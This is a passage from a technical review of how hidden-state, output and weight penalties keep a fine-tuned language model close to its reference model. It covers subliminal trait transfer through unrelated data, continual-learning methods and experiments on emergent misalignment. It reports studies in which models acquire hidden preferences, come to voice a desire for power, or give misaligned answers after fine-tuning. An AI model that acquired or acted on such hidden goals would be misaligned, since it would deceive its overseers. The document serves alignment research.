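These are all task scores. Wu and colleagues did not report how often the student and teacher agreed after swaps on texts outside the training set, so their experiment doesn't show how far the student learned to use its hidden states as the teacher does. The Minitron recommendation has the same limitation, because Muralidharan and colleagues judged the losses by how well the student predicted text and scored on benchmarks, and a hidden-state loss could preserve internal features without improving either.

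Testing for preserved internals also needs a baseline, because two models trained on similar data will resemble each other somewhat even without distillation. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) provides one for image models. It compares maps of the image regions each model uses to classify a picture, and counts how often the distilled student's map is closer to the teacher's than an independently trained student's map is. If distillation taught the student nothing about which regions the teacher uses, its map would be closer about half the time.

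The natural baseline for an anchored model is the same model fine-tuned on the same data without the penalty. Developers could run both versions and the reference on new texts, including harmful requests, and swap hidden states between pairs of texts. If the anchored version agrees with the reference after these swaps no more often than the unanchored version does, the penalty has not preserved how the model uses those states, whatever its benchmark scores.

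## What changes when the trained model starts as a copy of the reference?

The table compares a typical compression student with an anchored model.

| | Compression | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the hidden states | Often smaller in the student, which then needs a projection | Equal, so no projection |
| Number of layers | Usually smaller in the student, which then needs a layer mapping | Equal, so each layer pairs with itself |
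| Starting weights | Random, or copied from part of the teacher | All copied from the reference |
| Hidden-state loss at the first step | Large | Zero, with a zero gradient |
| The rest of the training loss | Usually rewards what the teacher does well | Rewards something the reference doesn't do yet |
| Best final distance | Usually as small as possible | Small, but above zero |

Many of the largest effects in the compression experiments came from differences in model size or from poor starting weights, so they don't occur in anchoring. The main difficulty in anchoring is that the penalty conflicts with the new task.

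### A penalty that starts at zero

At the first training step, the penalty is zero and so is its gradient, because a squared distance is flat at its minimum. The first update therefore comes entirely from the new task. Once the model has moved, the penalty pulls it back, and the pull grows with the distance.

Suppose the new task's score rises by 1 when one hidden unit's value rises by 1, the penalty is 5 times the squared change from the reference, and the learning rate is 0.01. The first step raises the value by 0.01. The penalty's gradient is then 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so the second step raises the value by only 0.009. The steps keep shrinking until the value settles at 0.1 above the reference, where the two gradients cancel. A larger penalty weight makes the value settle closer to the reference, but no finite weight keeps it exactly there.

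This depends on squaring the distance. Vujanic and Rückstieß used the plain Euclidean distance for their embedding model. With that distance, the penalty would pull back with a force of 5 however small the change, so the task's force of 1 could not move the value.

### The cost of a small weight change

For small changes, all three kinds of anchor have a simple approximate form. Let $D = \theta - \theta_0$ be the list of all weight changes. The weight anchor's penalty is the squared length of $D$, $D^\top D$.

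For the hidden-state anchor, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the anchored hidden states with respect to the weights, taken at $\theta_0$. Each entry gives the rate at which one hidden-state entry changes as one weight changes. For small $D$,

$$H(\theta_0 + D) \approx H(\theta_0) + J D$$

The hidden states therefore change by $JD$, whose squared length is $D^\top J^\top J D$. Averaging over texts gives $D^\top G D$, where $G$ is the average of $J^\top J$. Using MSE instead of the squared length only divides this by a constant.

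*Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) derives the cost of the KL anchor by expanding the divergence around $D = 0$. The constant term is zero because the two models are equal there. The linear term is also zero, because probabilities always sum to one, so small gains for some tokens cancel against losses for others. The first term that remains is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta_0} \,\|\, p_{\theta_0 + D}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} D^\top F D, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log p \; \nabla \log p^\top\big]$$

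$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, and the average is over texts and over tokens drawn from the reference's probabilities. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) describes the same matrix as the second derivative of the KL divergence.

In words, the three costs are:

- The weight anchor, $D^\top D$, charges the same for a given change in any weight, whatever the weight does.
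- The hidden-state anchor, $D^\top G D$, charges for a weight change only as far as it moves the anchored hidden states.
- The KL anchor, $\frac{1}{2} D^\top F D$, charges for a weight change only as far as it moves the log-probabilities of tokens, and likely tokens count for more.

Suppose a model gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, and training changes these to 0.55 and 0.45. The log-probabilities change by about +0.1 and −0.1, so the average squared change is 0.01 and the approximate KL divergence is 0.005, close to the exact figure of 0.00503. If a token's probability instead doubles from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the KL divergence is only 0.00003.

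The KL anchor is closely related to a hidden-state anchor on the last layer. If the output matrix $W$ stays fixed and $J$ now refers to the final hidden state, then

$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[J^\top W^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top\big) W J\big]$$

This is the Gauss-Newton form of the matrix. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that it equals the Fisher matrix for a family of distributions that includes the softmax. The Gauss-Newton form differs from $G$ only in the middle factor, which weights each direction of the hidden state by its effect on the output probabilities. For small changes, the KL anchor is thus a last-layer anchor that gives no weight to whatever doesn't affect the output on the texts being compared.

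Under this approximation, the order of the two models in the KL divergence also doesn't matter, because both orders have the same quadratic term. The order starts to matter as drift grows and the approximation becomes less accurate.

### Layers and texts that the penalty misses

The weights of layer 21 do not affect the hidden states at layer 20, so their columns in $J$ are zero and an anchor on layer 20 does not penalize changes to them. The same problem occurs if developers anchor every fifth layer of a 34-layer model. The last anchored layer is then layer 30, so training could change layers 31 to 34 and the output matrix without penalty unless the developers also anchored the last layer or the outputs.

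$G$ and $F$ are averages over particular texts, so they also don't penalize a weight change that has no effect on how the model processes those texts. A batch of 1,000 tokens gives 2.56 million hidden-state entries at one layer of width 2,560, so it can constrain at most 2.56 million independent directions of weight change. That is less than 0.1% of the directions in a model with 4 billion weights. More text constrains more directions, but only those that affect how the model processes that text.

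Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, measured how much of a weight change is visible through one task's outputs. They were mainly interested in quantum networks but tested ordinary ones for comparison. They first trained a network on digits and clothing, and then trained a copy of it, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals. A student that started from the original network learned to match the teacher's digit outputs on images of digits. Zhang and Chen calculated the part of the teacher's weight change that the student could recover from these outputs:

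$$D_{\text{visible}} = J^\top (J J^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} J D$$

Here $J$ is the derivative of the digit outputs, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. In a narrow fully connected network, the visible part accounted for about 11 percent of the change towards confusing the two classes, and the student confused them 41 percent as often as the teacher did, with a standard error of 16 points. Both figures fell as the fully connected networks got wider, and both were close to zero in convolutional networks.

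An output anchor on the digits would probably have done little to stop these networks from learning the confusion, because the penalty depends only on changes in the digit outputs. This evidence comes from very small networks, but it is another reason to include harmful requests among the anchor texts.

### An example with two hidden units

Consider two hidden units whose values training can shift by $a$ and $b$, with the same shift on every text. On the texts used for the anchor, the output depends only on the first unit. On the new task's texts it depends on both, and the task gains 1 for each unit of change in either. The penalty weight is 5. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the output anchor charge for the squared change in the output. The two losses are

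$$-a - b + 5(a^2 + b^2) \quad \text{and} \quad -a - b + 5a^2$$

| Anchor | Change in the first unit | Change in the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Outputs | 0.1 | Keeps growing while the task rewards it |

Both models' outputs have moved by 0.1 on the anchor texts, so comparing outputs there doesn't distinguish the models. Suppose the second unit has moved by 3 under the output anchor. On a harmful request that is in neither set of texts and whose answer depends on the second unit, that model's output would move by 3 and the other's by 0.1.

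The hidden-state anchor protects the model but also limits changes that the developers want. If a harmless task needs the second unit to move by 1, the full move gains 1 but incurs a penalty of 5, so training stops a tenth of the way there. Lowering the penalty weight to 0.5 would allow the full move, but because the same weight applies to both units, it would also let the first unit move by 1, which the developers don't want.

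The output anchor leaves the second unit free only because the anchor and the task use different texts. Kaczér and colleagues compute their penalties on the fine-tuning data. An output anchor on that data eventually resists every change that lowers the training loss, because the loss depends only on the outputs. This may help explain why their KL penalty hindered learning on the artificial arithmetic task. Developers who anchor outputs therefore have to choose between the task's texts, where the penalty directly opposes learning, and other texts, where it may miss some drift.

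### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Research on subliminal learning suggests that a model's outputs reveal more about its internals when the two models share a starting point. Output anchors may therefore work better here than the example suggests, and better than they did for the compression students, which matched their teachers' outputs with quite different hidden states.

Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write unrelated text, such as number sequences. A student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with a preference for cats in Qwen2.5-7B. The student named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1 percent of answers, up from 3.1 percent before training. After training on numbers from a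 teacher without the preference, the figure was 2.9 percent.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single small training step, and the matrix $F$ gives a short way to see why it holds. Suppose a teacher starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one small step $D_T$ that lowers the loss for its trait. The student, also at $\theta_0$, takes one step towards the teacher's output probabilities on some unrelated text. Its step is $D_S = \eta F D_T$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The product of the two steps is

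$$D_T^\top D_S = \eta \, D_T^\top F D_T \geq 0$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's step, whatever the text, and if the product is positive, the student's loss for the trait also falls. Apart from constant factors, the product also contains the KL anchor's penalty for $D_T$. So to this approximation, an output anchor on a text would penalize any trait that a student can learn from that text. If the two models start from different weights, their derivatives differ, the product can be negative, and the argument fails.

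The theorem covers one step and doesn't say how strong the effect is. Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed the effect through a whole training run in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. They gave a digit classifier three extra outputs that its training ignored, then trained a copy of the original network to match only those three outputs on images of random noise. The copy learned to classify 55 percent of real digits correctly, averaged over 100 runs. Its updates pointed very slightly towards better digit classification, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When the researchers removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to 10 percent, which is chance level, although the copy matched the three outputs just as well.

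In a similar experiment, Li and colleagues' student reached 75 percent accuracy with the teacher's starting weights and 10 percent with different ones.

### Hidden states that follow the outputs

Subliminal learning changes a student's hidden states as well as its answers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured how a system prompt such as "You love cats" shifts a teacher's hidden states on average. Fine-tuning on numbers the teacher generated shifted the student's hidden states in a similar direction, even though no loss compared the two models' hidden states. When the researchers set the student's hidden states back to the reference's values along the direction the student had learned, more than half of the trait disappeared.

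The students' shifts only partly match the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.63 between them, and the students moved only 26 percent of the way along the teacher's direction.

A trait such as refusing harmful requests is more complicated than a favourite animal, because the model should show it only in certain situations. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a conditional trait in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens on 90,000 number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The student still learned part of the rule, answering in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names.

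A student can learn much more from the teacher's probabilities than from only the tokens the teacher chose. Dubiński and colleagues also taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text explained 38 percent of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92 percent for the teacher. A student trained only on the teacher's chosen tokens explained none of it. An output anchor uses the probabilities, so it gets the stronger signal.

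*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* tests an output anchor against this kind of drift. The researchers fine-tuned models on number sequences from teacher models with a favourite animal, and penalised the KL divergence from the original model on the same sequences. The probability of naming the animal rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points without the penalty and 0.2 points with it. When the models were trained on worked solutions to mathematics problems instead, the penalty reduced the rise from 3.32 to 0.85 points, while their improvement in mathematics fell only from 23.0 to 22.2 points. The penalty limited the preference for the animal even though it compared the models only on text that never mentioned the animal.

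That penalty stayed at full strength for the first third of training and then faded to zero. Kitkana and Arora tried a similar schedule on their digit classifier, and accuracy fell only from 55 to 49 percent. The unwanted learning sped up as the penalty faded, so a penalty that fades out before training ends can't be relied on in every setting.

### How much depends on the shared start

The studies disagree about when subliminal learning happens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and disappeared when training updated all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50 percent of answers under the system prompt used in training, but only 13 percent without a system prompt. By contrast, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang,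 Anand and Paulo, 2026) found the effect when training updated all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small language model.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the shared start matters. They trained students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and counted how many students gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 percent did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19 percent did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A shared start greatly strengthened the effect but wasn't strictly necessary.

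Students that started from the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage when they learned from the teacher's full output probabilities, as they would with an output anchor. The preference also passed between different models. This may be partly because the probabilities reveal the preference directly. A teacher that favors bears makes the word "bear" slightly more likely in any text. In tests that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, most of the effect disappeared when Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss. Some remained when teacher and student came from the same model, but almost none remained when a 160-million-parameter teacher trained a 410-million-parameter student.

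The compression evidence against output matching also comes mostly from students that did not start as copies of their teachers. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100 to match a teacher, using separate random seeds. They scored how closely a linear map could relate the two models' final hidden states, with 1 for a perfect relation. Students trained with KL divergence scored 0.52, and students trained on the squared difference between logits scored 0.76. An anchored model starts as a copy of its reference, so its score starts at 1 and the anchor only has to preserve it.

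Output anchors may therefore preserve a model's internals better than compression results suggest. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because subliminal learning passes on only part of most traits, and the two-unit example shows that a feature can drift without affecting the outputs being compared. Developers could constrain the final hidden states more tightly by penalising squared differences between logits instead of KL divergence, although this would also penalise harmless changes to very unlikely tokens.

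The choice of text could also matter. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the student chose cats 91 percent of the time when the cat-loving teacher continued number sequences, 63 percent with random gibberish, and 34 percent when the teacher answered medical questions. They argue that unstructured text exercises more of the network. If so, developers could easily add such text to an anchor, alongside harmful requests, but none of these studies tested it for that purpose.

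### Compute and memory

Hidden-state and output anchors make each training step slower because the reference has to run as well. A training step normally consists of a forward pass, which computes the outputs, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients and takes about twice as long. The reference needs only a forward pass, so it makes each step roughly a third longer. With LoRA, the backward pass is shorter because it skips the gradients of the frozen weights, so running the reference makes each step around half as long again.

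Separate anchor texts take more compute, because the model being trained must also run forward and backward passes on them. Anchoring on one extra token for every token of new training data would more than double the compute.

Compression can require even more computation. Muralidharan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter student with a 15-billion-parameter teacher. By the same rule of thumb, the teacher's forward pass took more computation than the student's whole training step.

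If developers train all the weights, they need to keep a second, unchanged copy of the model in memory as the reference. For a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, that copy takes 14 gigabytes. LoRA avoids the second copy because the model with its adapter switched off is the reference.

The reference's hidden states also take up memory. The table gives rough figures for a model with 34 layers, a width of 2,560 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, processing eight texts of 2,048 tokens each at two bytes per number.

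| What developers store from the reference | Per token | Per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of all 34 layers | 174 kilobytes | 2.9 gigabytes |
| Hidden states of every fifth layer | 31 kilobytes | 0.5 gigabytes |
| Probabilities of all tokens | 256 kilobytes | 4.2 gigabytes |
| Final hidden state only | 5 kilobytes | 0.08 gigabytes |

Storing all the output probabilities takes more memory than storing the hidden states of every layer. Developers can avoid this by storing only the final hidden states and computing the probabilities from them a few tokens at a time. They could also store probabilities for only the most likely tokens, as several distillation methods do, but the anchor would then leave out most of the vocabulary.

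Since the reference never changes, developers can also compute its hidden states once for a fixed set of anchor texts and reuse them in every later round of training. Storing the states from every fifth layer would take about 31 gigabytes of disk space for a million tokens. This doesn't work for texts that the model writes during training, because those are new each time.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained students to match the cat-loving teacher's hidden state on a random selection of its 3,584 entries. With 500 entries, the students chose cats about 88 percent of the time, close to the teacher's 90 percent. Even with two to five entries, the rate was 50 to 63 percent. An anchor might also need only a fraction of each hidden state, although a strong preference for cats is probably easier to detect in a few entries than a small change in how a model handles harmful requests.

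## Do hidden-state penalties preserve abilities when a model is trained on one task after another?

Continual learning studies models that train on a series of tasks. Since 2016, researchers in the field have used penalties like these to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets much worse at earlier tasks while learning a new one. The model starts each task as a copy of its earlier self, so results from continual learning are more relevant to anchoring than the compression results are.

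### How to measure forgetting

Suppose a model learns $T$ tasks in order, and let $a_{i,j}$ be its score on task $i$ after it has trained on task $j$. Two averages summarise the outcome:

$$\text{final score} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{i,T}, \qquad \text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{i=1}^{T-1} (a_{i,T} - a_{i,i})$$

Backward transfer is the average change in a task's score since the model finished learning it, so a negative number means forgetting. A model that scores 60 and 70 on its first two tasks right after learning each one, but 50 and 66 at the end of training, has a backward transfer of −7. If it scores 80 on the third and last task, its final score, the average across all three tasks, is 65.3.

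Backward transfer can look good because the model learned little and so had little to forget. Neither measure covers abilities the model had before the first task. Those abilities matter most for anchoring, and some studies test them separately.

### From old outputs to hidden layers

*Learning without Forgetting* (2016) used output matching to protect image classifiers. Before training on a new task, the researchers run its images through the old network and record the outputs for the old tasks. The network then learns the new labels while a distillation loss keeps its old-task outputs close to the recorded ones. The method doesn't require storing the old images, but the new ones may be a poor substitute. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) notes that the method can help when the old and new tasks are similar.

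*Less-forgetting Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2016) matches the new network's last hidden layer to the old network's and freezes the output layer. A later version, *Less-forgetful Learning for Domain Expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), uses half the squared distance between the two networks' last hidden layers as the penalty. Freezing the output layer guards against a kind of forgetting that a penalty on hidden states alone would not prevent. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) describes this kind of forgetting, in which the hidden states stay intact but the output layer no longer fits them.

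*PODNet* (2020) extended the penalty to the whole network. It compares pooled features, which combine values from many image positions into one, so the penalty ignores some rearrangements within the image. The researchers chose the pooling to balance retaining old classes against learning new ones.

### LDIFS and its cost to the new task

Mukhoti and colleagues tested LDIFS mainly on CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million captioned images to give an image and its caption similar vectors. They fine-tuned the part that processes images, the image encoder, on one classification dataset at a time with the loss

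$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| \Phi_{\theta}(x_i) - \Phi_{\theta_0}(x_i) \right\|_2^2$$

For an image $x_i$, the vector $\Phi$ contains the hidden states at five points spread through the network. Each point supplies 50 tokens of 768 numbers, so $\Phi$ has 192,000 numbers. The researchers scaled each point's part of the vector to length one before joining the parts, so the penalty, like the cosine loss, ignores changes in a layer's overall scale.

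The paper measured forgetting by freezing the fine-tuned encoder, training a new linear classifier on its features for another dataset, and comparing the accuracy with the original encoder's. The table averages the paper's published results over ten fine-tuning datasets, including cars, textures, satellite images and traffic signs. All three methods started from the same kind of classifier.

| Penalty | Accuracy on the new task | Change on other datasets |
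|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6 | −2.6 |
| Distance between weights | 90.7 | +0.3 |
| LDIFS | 91.7 | +0.9 |

The weight penalty prevented forgetting on average but lowered accuracy on the new task by 0.9 points. LDIFS did not lower new-task accuracy on average, although it did on some datasets. After training on house numbers, for example, the model without a penalty scored 97.5 percent on them and lost 8.7 points elsewhere. With LDIFS it scored 97.0 percent and lost 0.3 points elsewhere. On textures, which had only 1,880 training images, LDIFS raised new-task accuracy by one to three points, as a regulariser might.

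Mukhoti and colleagues used a strength of $\lambda = 10$ for all their LDIFS results, having chosen it from seven values for its accuracy on held-out images from the new tasks. The results therefore don't show how much accuracy developers would have to give up to reduce forgetting further. A better-tuned weight penalty might also narrow the gap.

Training a new classifier is also a lenient test, because the classifier can learn to use features that have moved. A stricter test is to classify each image by comparing its CLIP vector with vectors for the class names from CLIP's text encoder, which stayed fixed during this fine-tuning. After training on CIFAR-10 without a penalty, accuracy at recognising car models fell by 8.3 points with a new classifier but by 36.9 points with the text encoder. With LDIFS, the drops were 1.3 and 4.0 points. LDIFS kept most features in the directions that the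 text encoder already used, which is encouraging for developers who rely on fixed probes.

### Output, hidden-state and weight penalties compared

Mukhoti and colleagues also compared the methods on three sequences of three tasks. Each sequence started with house numbers, moved to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or cars, and ended with aerial photographs. The table shows averages over the three sequences, with changes measured in percentage points from the best accuracy at any earlier stage.

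| Method | First task | Second task | Six other datasets | Accuracy on last task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −3.3 | −4.3 | −4.3 | 94.2 |
| Output matching (Learning without Forgetting) | −3.9 | −3.0 | −4.1 | 94.0 |
| Last hidden layer (less-forgetting learning) | −3.4 | −2.7 | −3.7 | 94.6 |
| Distance between weights | −3.7 | −0.5 | −0.7 | 93.4 |
| LDIFS | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.1 |

Matching the last hidden layer reduced forgetting by only 0.3 to 0.5 points compared with matching outputs. LDIFS, which also matches earlier layers, reduced it much more. In a separate test, a model trained on satellite images retained less when Mukhoti and colleagues restricted LDIFS to the last layer. The older methods differ from LDIFS in other details, so the number of layers may not explain the whole gap.

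Continual learning methods often do no better than retraining on all the data from the sequence so far. Here, retraining lost only 0.1 points on the first task, less than LDIFS, but 4.8 points on the six other datasets. Unlike LDIFS, it did not protect abilities outside the sequence. Such protection would be valuable for alignment because developers can't list every situation in which they want a model to behave well. The penalty also preserves flaws, and Mukhoti and colleagues warn that biases in the original model can persist.

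### SEEKR's attention matching in language models

In *SEEKR*, He, Guo and colleagues (2024) matched attention distributions, as MiniLM does, but to prevent forgetting. They first gave a language model that had learned several tasks text from an earlier task. The model predicted the text better when they replaced its attention weights with those from a copy saved after it learned that task, so changes in attention seemed to account for part of the forgetting.

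Their method has four steps:

1. After each task, save a small random share of its examples, along with the model's outputs and attention weights on them.
2. Score each attention head by how strongly the old tasks' losses depend on its attention weights, multiplied by how much those weights have changed so far.
3. Select the 24 layers with the highest total scores, then the 128 highest-scoring heads within them. LLaMA-2-7B, one of the models they used, has 1,024 heads.
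4. During later tasks, train on the saved examples too, and penalise the KL divergence between saved and current attention distributions in the selected heads. The model also learns from the saved answers and output probabilities.

He and colleagues tested this on TRACE, a series of eight tasks that include financial text, code and arithmetic. The table shows averages over two task orders for the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B. The "right after learning" column is calculated as the final score minus seven eighths of the backward transfer.

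| Method | Old examples kept | Right after learning | Final score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | None | 56.8 | 46.4 | −11.9 |
| Learning without Forgetting | None | 46.5 | 41.1 | −6.2 |
| Replay of old examples | 1% | 56.5 | 47.8 | −10.0 |
| Replay and output matching | 1% | 56.3 | 47.9 | −9.6 |
| SEEKR | 1% | 57.1 | 54.8 | −2.6 |
| Replay and output matching | 10% | 57.3 | 54.5 | −3.2 |
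| SEEKR | 10% | 57.9 | 57.8 | −0.2 |

Adding attention matching to replay and output matching raised the final score by 6.9 points when the model kept 1 percent of the old examples, and by 3.2 points when it kept 10 percent. This didn't reduce what the model learned at first. Choosing the heads at random still gave a final score of 52.9, so most of the gain came from matching attention rather than from how the heads were chosen.

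Learning without Forgetting roughly halved forgetting, but its final scores were lower than ordinary fine-tuning's because the model learned each task less well, by about 10 points. It compares outputs on the new task's text, where, as explained earlier, an output anchor directly conflicts with learning.

SEEKR also protected abilities the model had before training on the task sequence. The original model averaged 47.8 on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 43.5, while SEEKR with 1 percent replay lowered it only to 46.7. He and colleagues don't report these tests for replay with output matching, so it's unclear how much of the protection came from matching attention.

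### Looser penalties on the last layer

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GeRe*, compared a language model with its original version on the same set of about 1,000 general texts for every new task. To allow small changes, they penalised the model only when an entry of the last hidden state crossed a threshold one standard deviation from its average, with both statistics calculated over those texts.

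Suppose an entry has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the original model gives it a value of 1.5. A rise to 3 or a fall to 1.1 incurs no penalty, but a fall to 0.8 incurs a penalty of 0.2. In GeRe's experiments, this penalty worked better than replaying the texts alone, matching outputs by KL divergence, or matching hidden states by squared or absolute error. The tolerance is a drawback for alignment, because an entry can move by up to two standard deviations between the thresholds without a penalty.

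In *SAE-FD*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate useful features before matching them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a much longer one with only a few active entries, each ideally standing for one concept. Theirs turned 4,096 numbers from the last layer into 32,768 features. One part of their penalty preserves the overall direction of the feature vector. The other preserves the strength of the features that were active on saved examples and leaves the inactive ones free for new tasks. On TRACE, their method reached a final score of 52.7 and a backward transfer of −0.46, with 34 percent less forgetting than the best earlier method in their comparison. These scores aren't directly comparable with SEEKR's, because Zhang, Li and colleagues trained LoRA adapters while He and colleagues trained all the weights.

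SAE-FD also adjusts the penalty's weight during training so that the penalty makes up a constant share $\rho$ of the total loss:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\rho}{1 - \rho} \cdot \frac{L_{\text{task}}}{L_{\text{drift}}}$$

This avoids tuning a fixed weight for every task, but it works poorly for an anchor. If drift quadruples the penalty while the task loss stays the same, the rule cuts the weight to a quarter. If the penalty is a squared distance, the model is then twice as far from the reference but is pulled back half as strongly. SAE-FD sets upper and lower limits on the weight, but these only partly solve the problem.

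### Adding hidden states to self-distillation

A newer group of methods uses the model as its own teacher and compares only outputs. One is SDFT, from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes SDFT's teacher as the current model with a demonstration in its prompt, and the training text as answers the student writes. Forgetting seems to depend on who writes the answers. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a model forgot more when it trained directly on the teacher's written answers than when it learned from its own attempts.

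Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, tested self-distillation with and without a hidden-state loss. The teacher is given a text with new information, and the student learns to respond the same way without the text. The loss combines the KL divergence between outputs with the MSE between hidden states at every layer. They taught 50 facts to Qwen2.5-14B one after another, training only small additions to the feed-forward networks each time.

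Learning is the share of the text's benefit that the student kept, and retention is the share of its original performance on other questions that it kept. In one version that adjusted existing weights, the hidden-state loss raised retention by 2.7 points but lowered learning by 4.0. In another that added new hidden units, the loss improved both. The best version kept 88.9 percent of the benefit after all 50 facts and retained 99.8 percent of the original performance.

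This is the most direct test here of what hidden states add to output-based self-distillation, but it measures more than anchoring. On the new facts, the same loss trains the student to move towards hidden states that contain new information, so it helps the student learn as well as limiting drift.

### Fixed and moving references

These methods use different references, and the choice determines which changes they resist.

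| Method | Reference | What the models process |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without Forgetting | The model from just before the current task | The new task's data |
| SEEKR and SAE-FD | A snapshot from the end of each old task | Saved examples from that task |
| GeRe | The original model | General texts |
| Cortex | The model before the latest update | Questions about earlier facts |
| Cortex, second reference | The original model | General questions |

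Mukhoti and colleagues define LDIFS by the distance from the pre-trained model, but when they describe the three-task sequences, they don't say whether that model stays the reference throughout.

In the earlier example of a single hidden unit, the task and the penalty balanced when the unit had moved by 0.1. If the reference is reset to the unit's new value after each task, ten tasks that push in the same direction shift the unit by 1.0, and ten that push up or down at random typically shift it by about 0.3. A fixed reference keeps the unit within 0.1 of its original value. But if the second task doesn't need the change that the first task made, the penalty pulls the unit back toward the fixed reference and erases what the model learned from the first task. Cortex avoids some of this conflict by using two references and comparing the model with each on different text.

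Small updates can add up when nothing restrains them. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), a model was trained on 100 passages in turn with SEAL, a method in which the model generates its own training data. It answered 13.7 percent of questions correctly right after the updates but retained only 1.3 percent, which the researchers attribute to compounding drift. SEAL did not anchor the model to any reference, so the result doesn't show that a moving reference would fail in the same way.

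In the Cortex experiments, a moving reference worked well for the facts. The best version had 91.3 percent of the benefit right after each fact's own update and lost only 2.4 points by the end. This result depended on comparing the models on questions about the earlier facts. Without those questions, accuracy on a fact after 25 further updates fell from over 96 percent to 40.5 percent in that version and 8.0 percent in the other. Both versions were still anchored to the original model on general questions, but this did not protect the newer facts.

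None of these studies changes only the reference. The closest evidence is DINOv3's poor result with a late checkpoint as the reference. For alignment, the case for a fixed reference therefore rests mostly on the argument about accumulated drift.

### Retained skills and changed values

Almost all of these results concern skills. He and colleagues started from chat models that already followed instructions, but did not check whether the models still refused harmful requests after training. *SEAT* (2025) comes closer to testing a disposition. It aims to preserve a model's habit of declining questions about things the model doesn't know while teaching it new facts, and reports strong retention of that habit. The paper also notes that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the tasks that continual learning usually measures.

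A model can also keep its skills while its values change. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used Cortex to make models express a desire for power without being instructed to. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 showed about 95 to 100 percent of the effect that such an instruction has, and their retention scores stayed at 99 to 100 percent. Those scores measured only whether the answers were still fluent, so they could not detect the change in values. A test of mathematics or general knowledge could miss it too. Kaczér and colleagues measured harmful changes directly when they tested LDIFS against emergent misalignment.

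## Do hidden-state penalties preserve alignment during fine-tuning?

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models on data that causes emergent misalignment, and compared LDIFS with a KL penalty and several other defences.

### LDIFS and KL against emergent misalignment

They used four datasets. One contains code with hidden security flaws, and the other three contain subtly harmful answers to innocent questions about law, medicine and security. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA on 5,400 examples from one dataset at a time, in a single pass. Then they asked it 24 open-ended questions on other subjects. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

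LDIFS covered every fifth layer, and both LDIFS and the KL penalty used only the fine-tuning examples. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to the general questions.

| Defence | Legal | Medical | Security | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.29 | 19.75 | 26.25 | 4.01 |
| LDIFS | 26.75 | 20.21 | 24.42 | 3.64 |
| KL penalty | 2.21 | 1.58 | 2.04 | 0.38 |
| Persona vector | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.75 | 0.08 |
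| Selected safe examples | 0.79 | 1.48 | 1.26 | 0.30 |

LDIFS made no clear difference. The average over the four datasets was 18.8 percent both with and without it, compared with 1.6 percent for the KL penalty and 0.08 percent for the original model.

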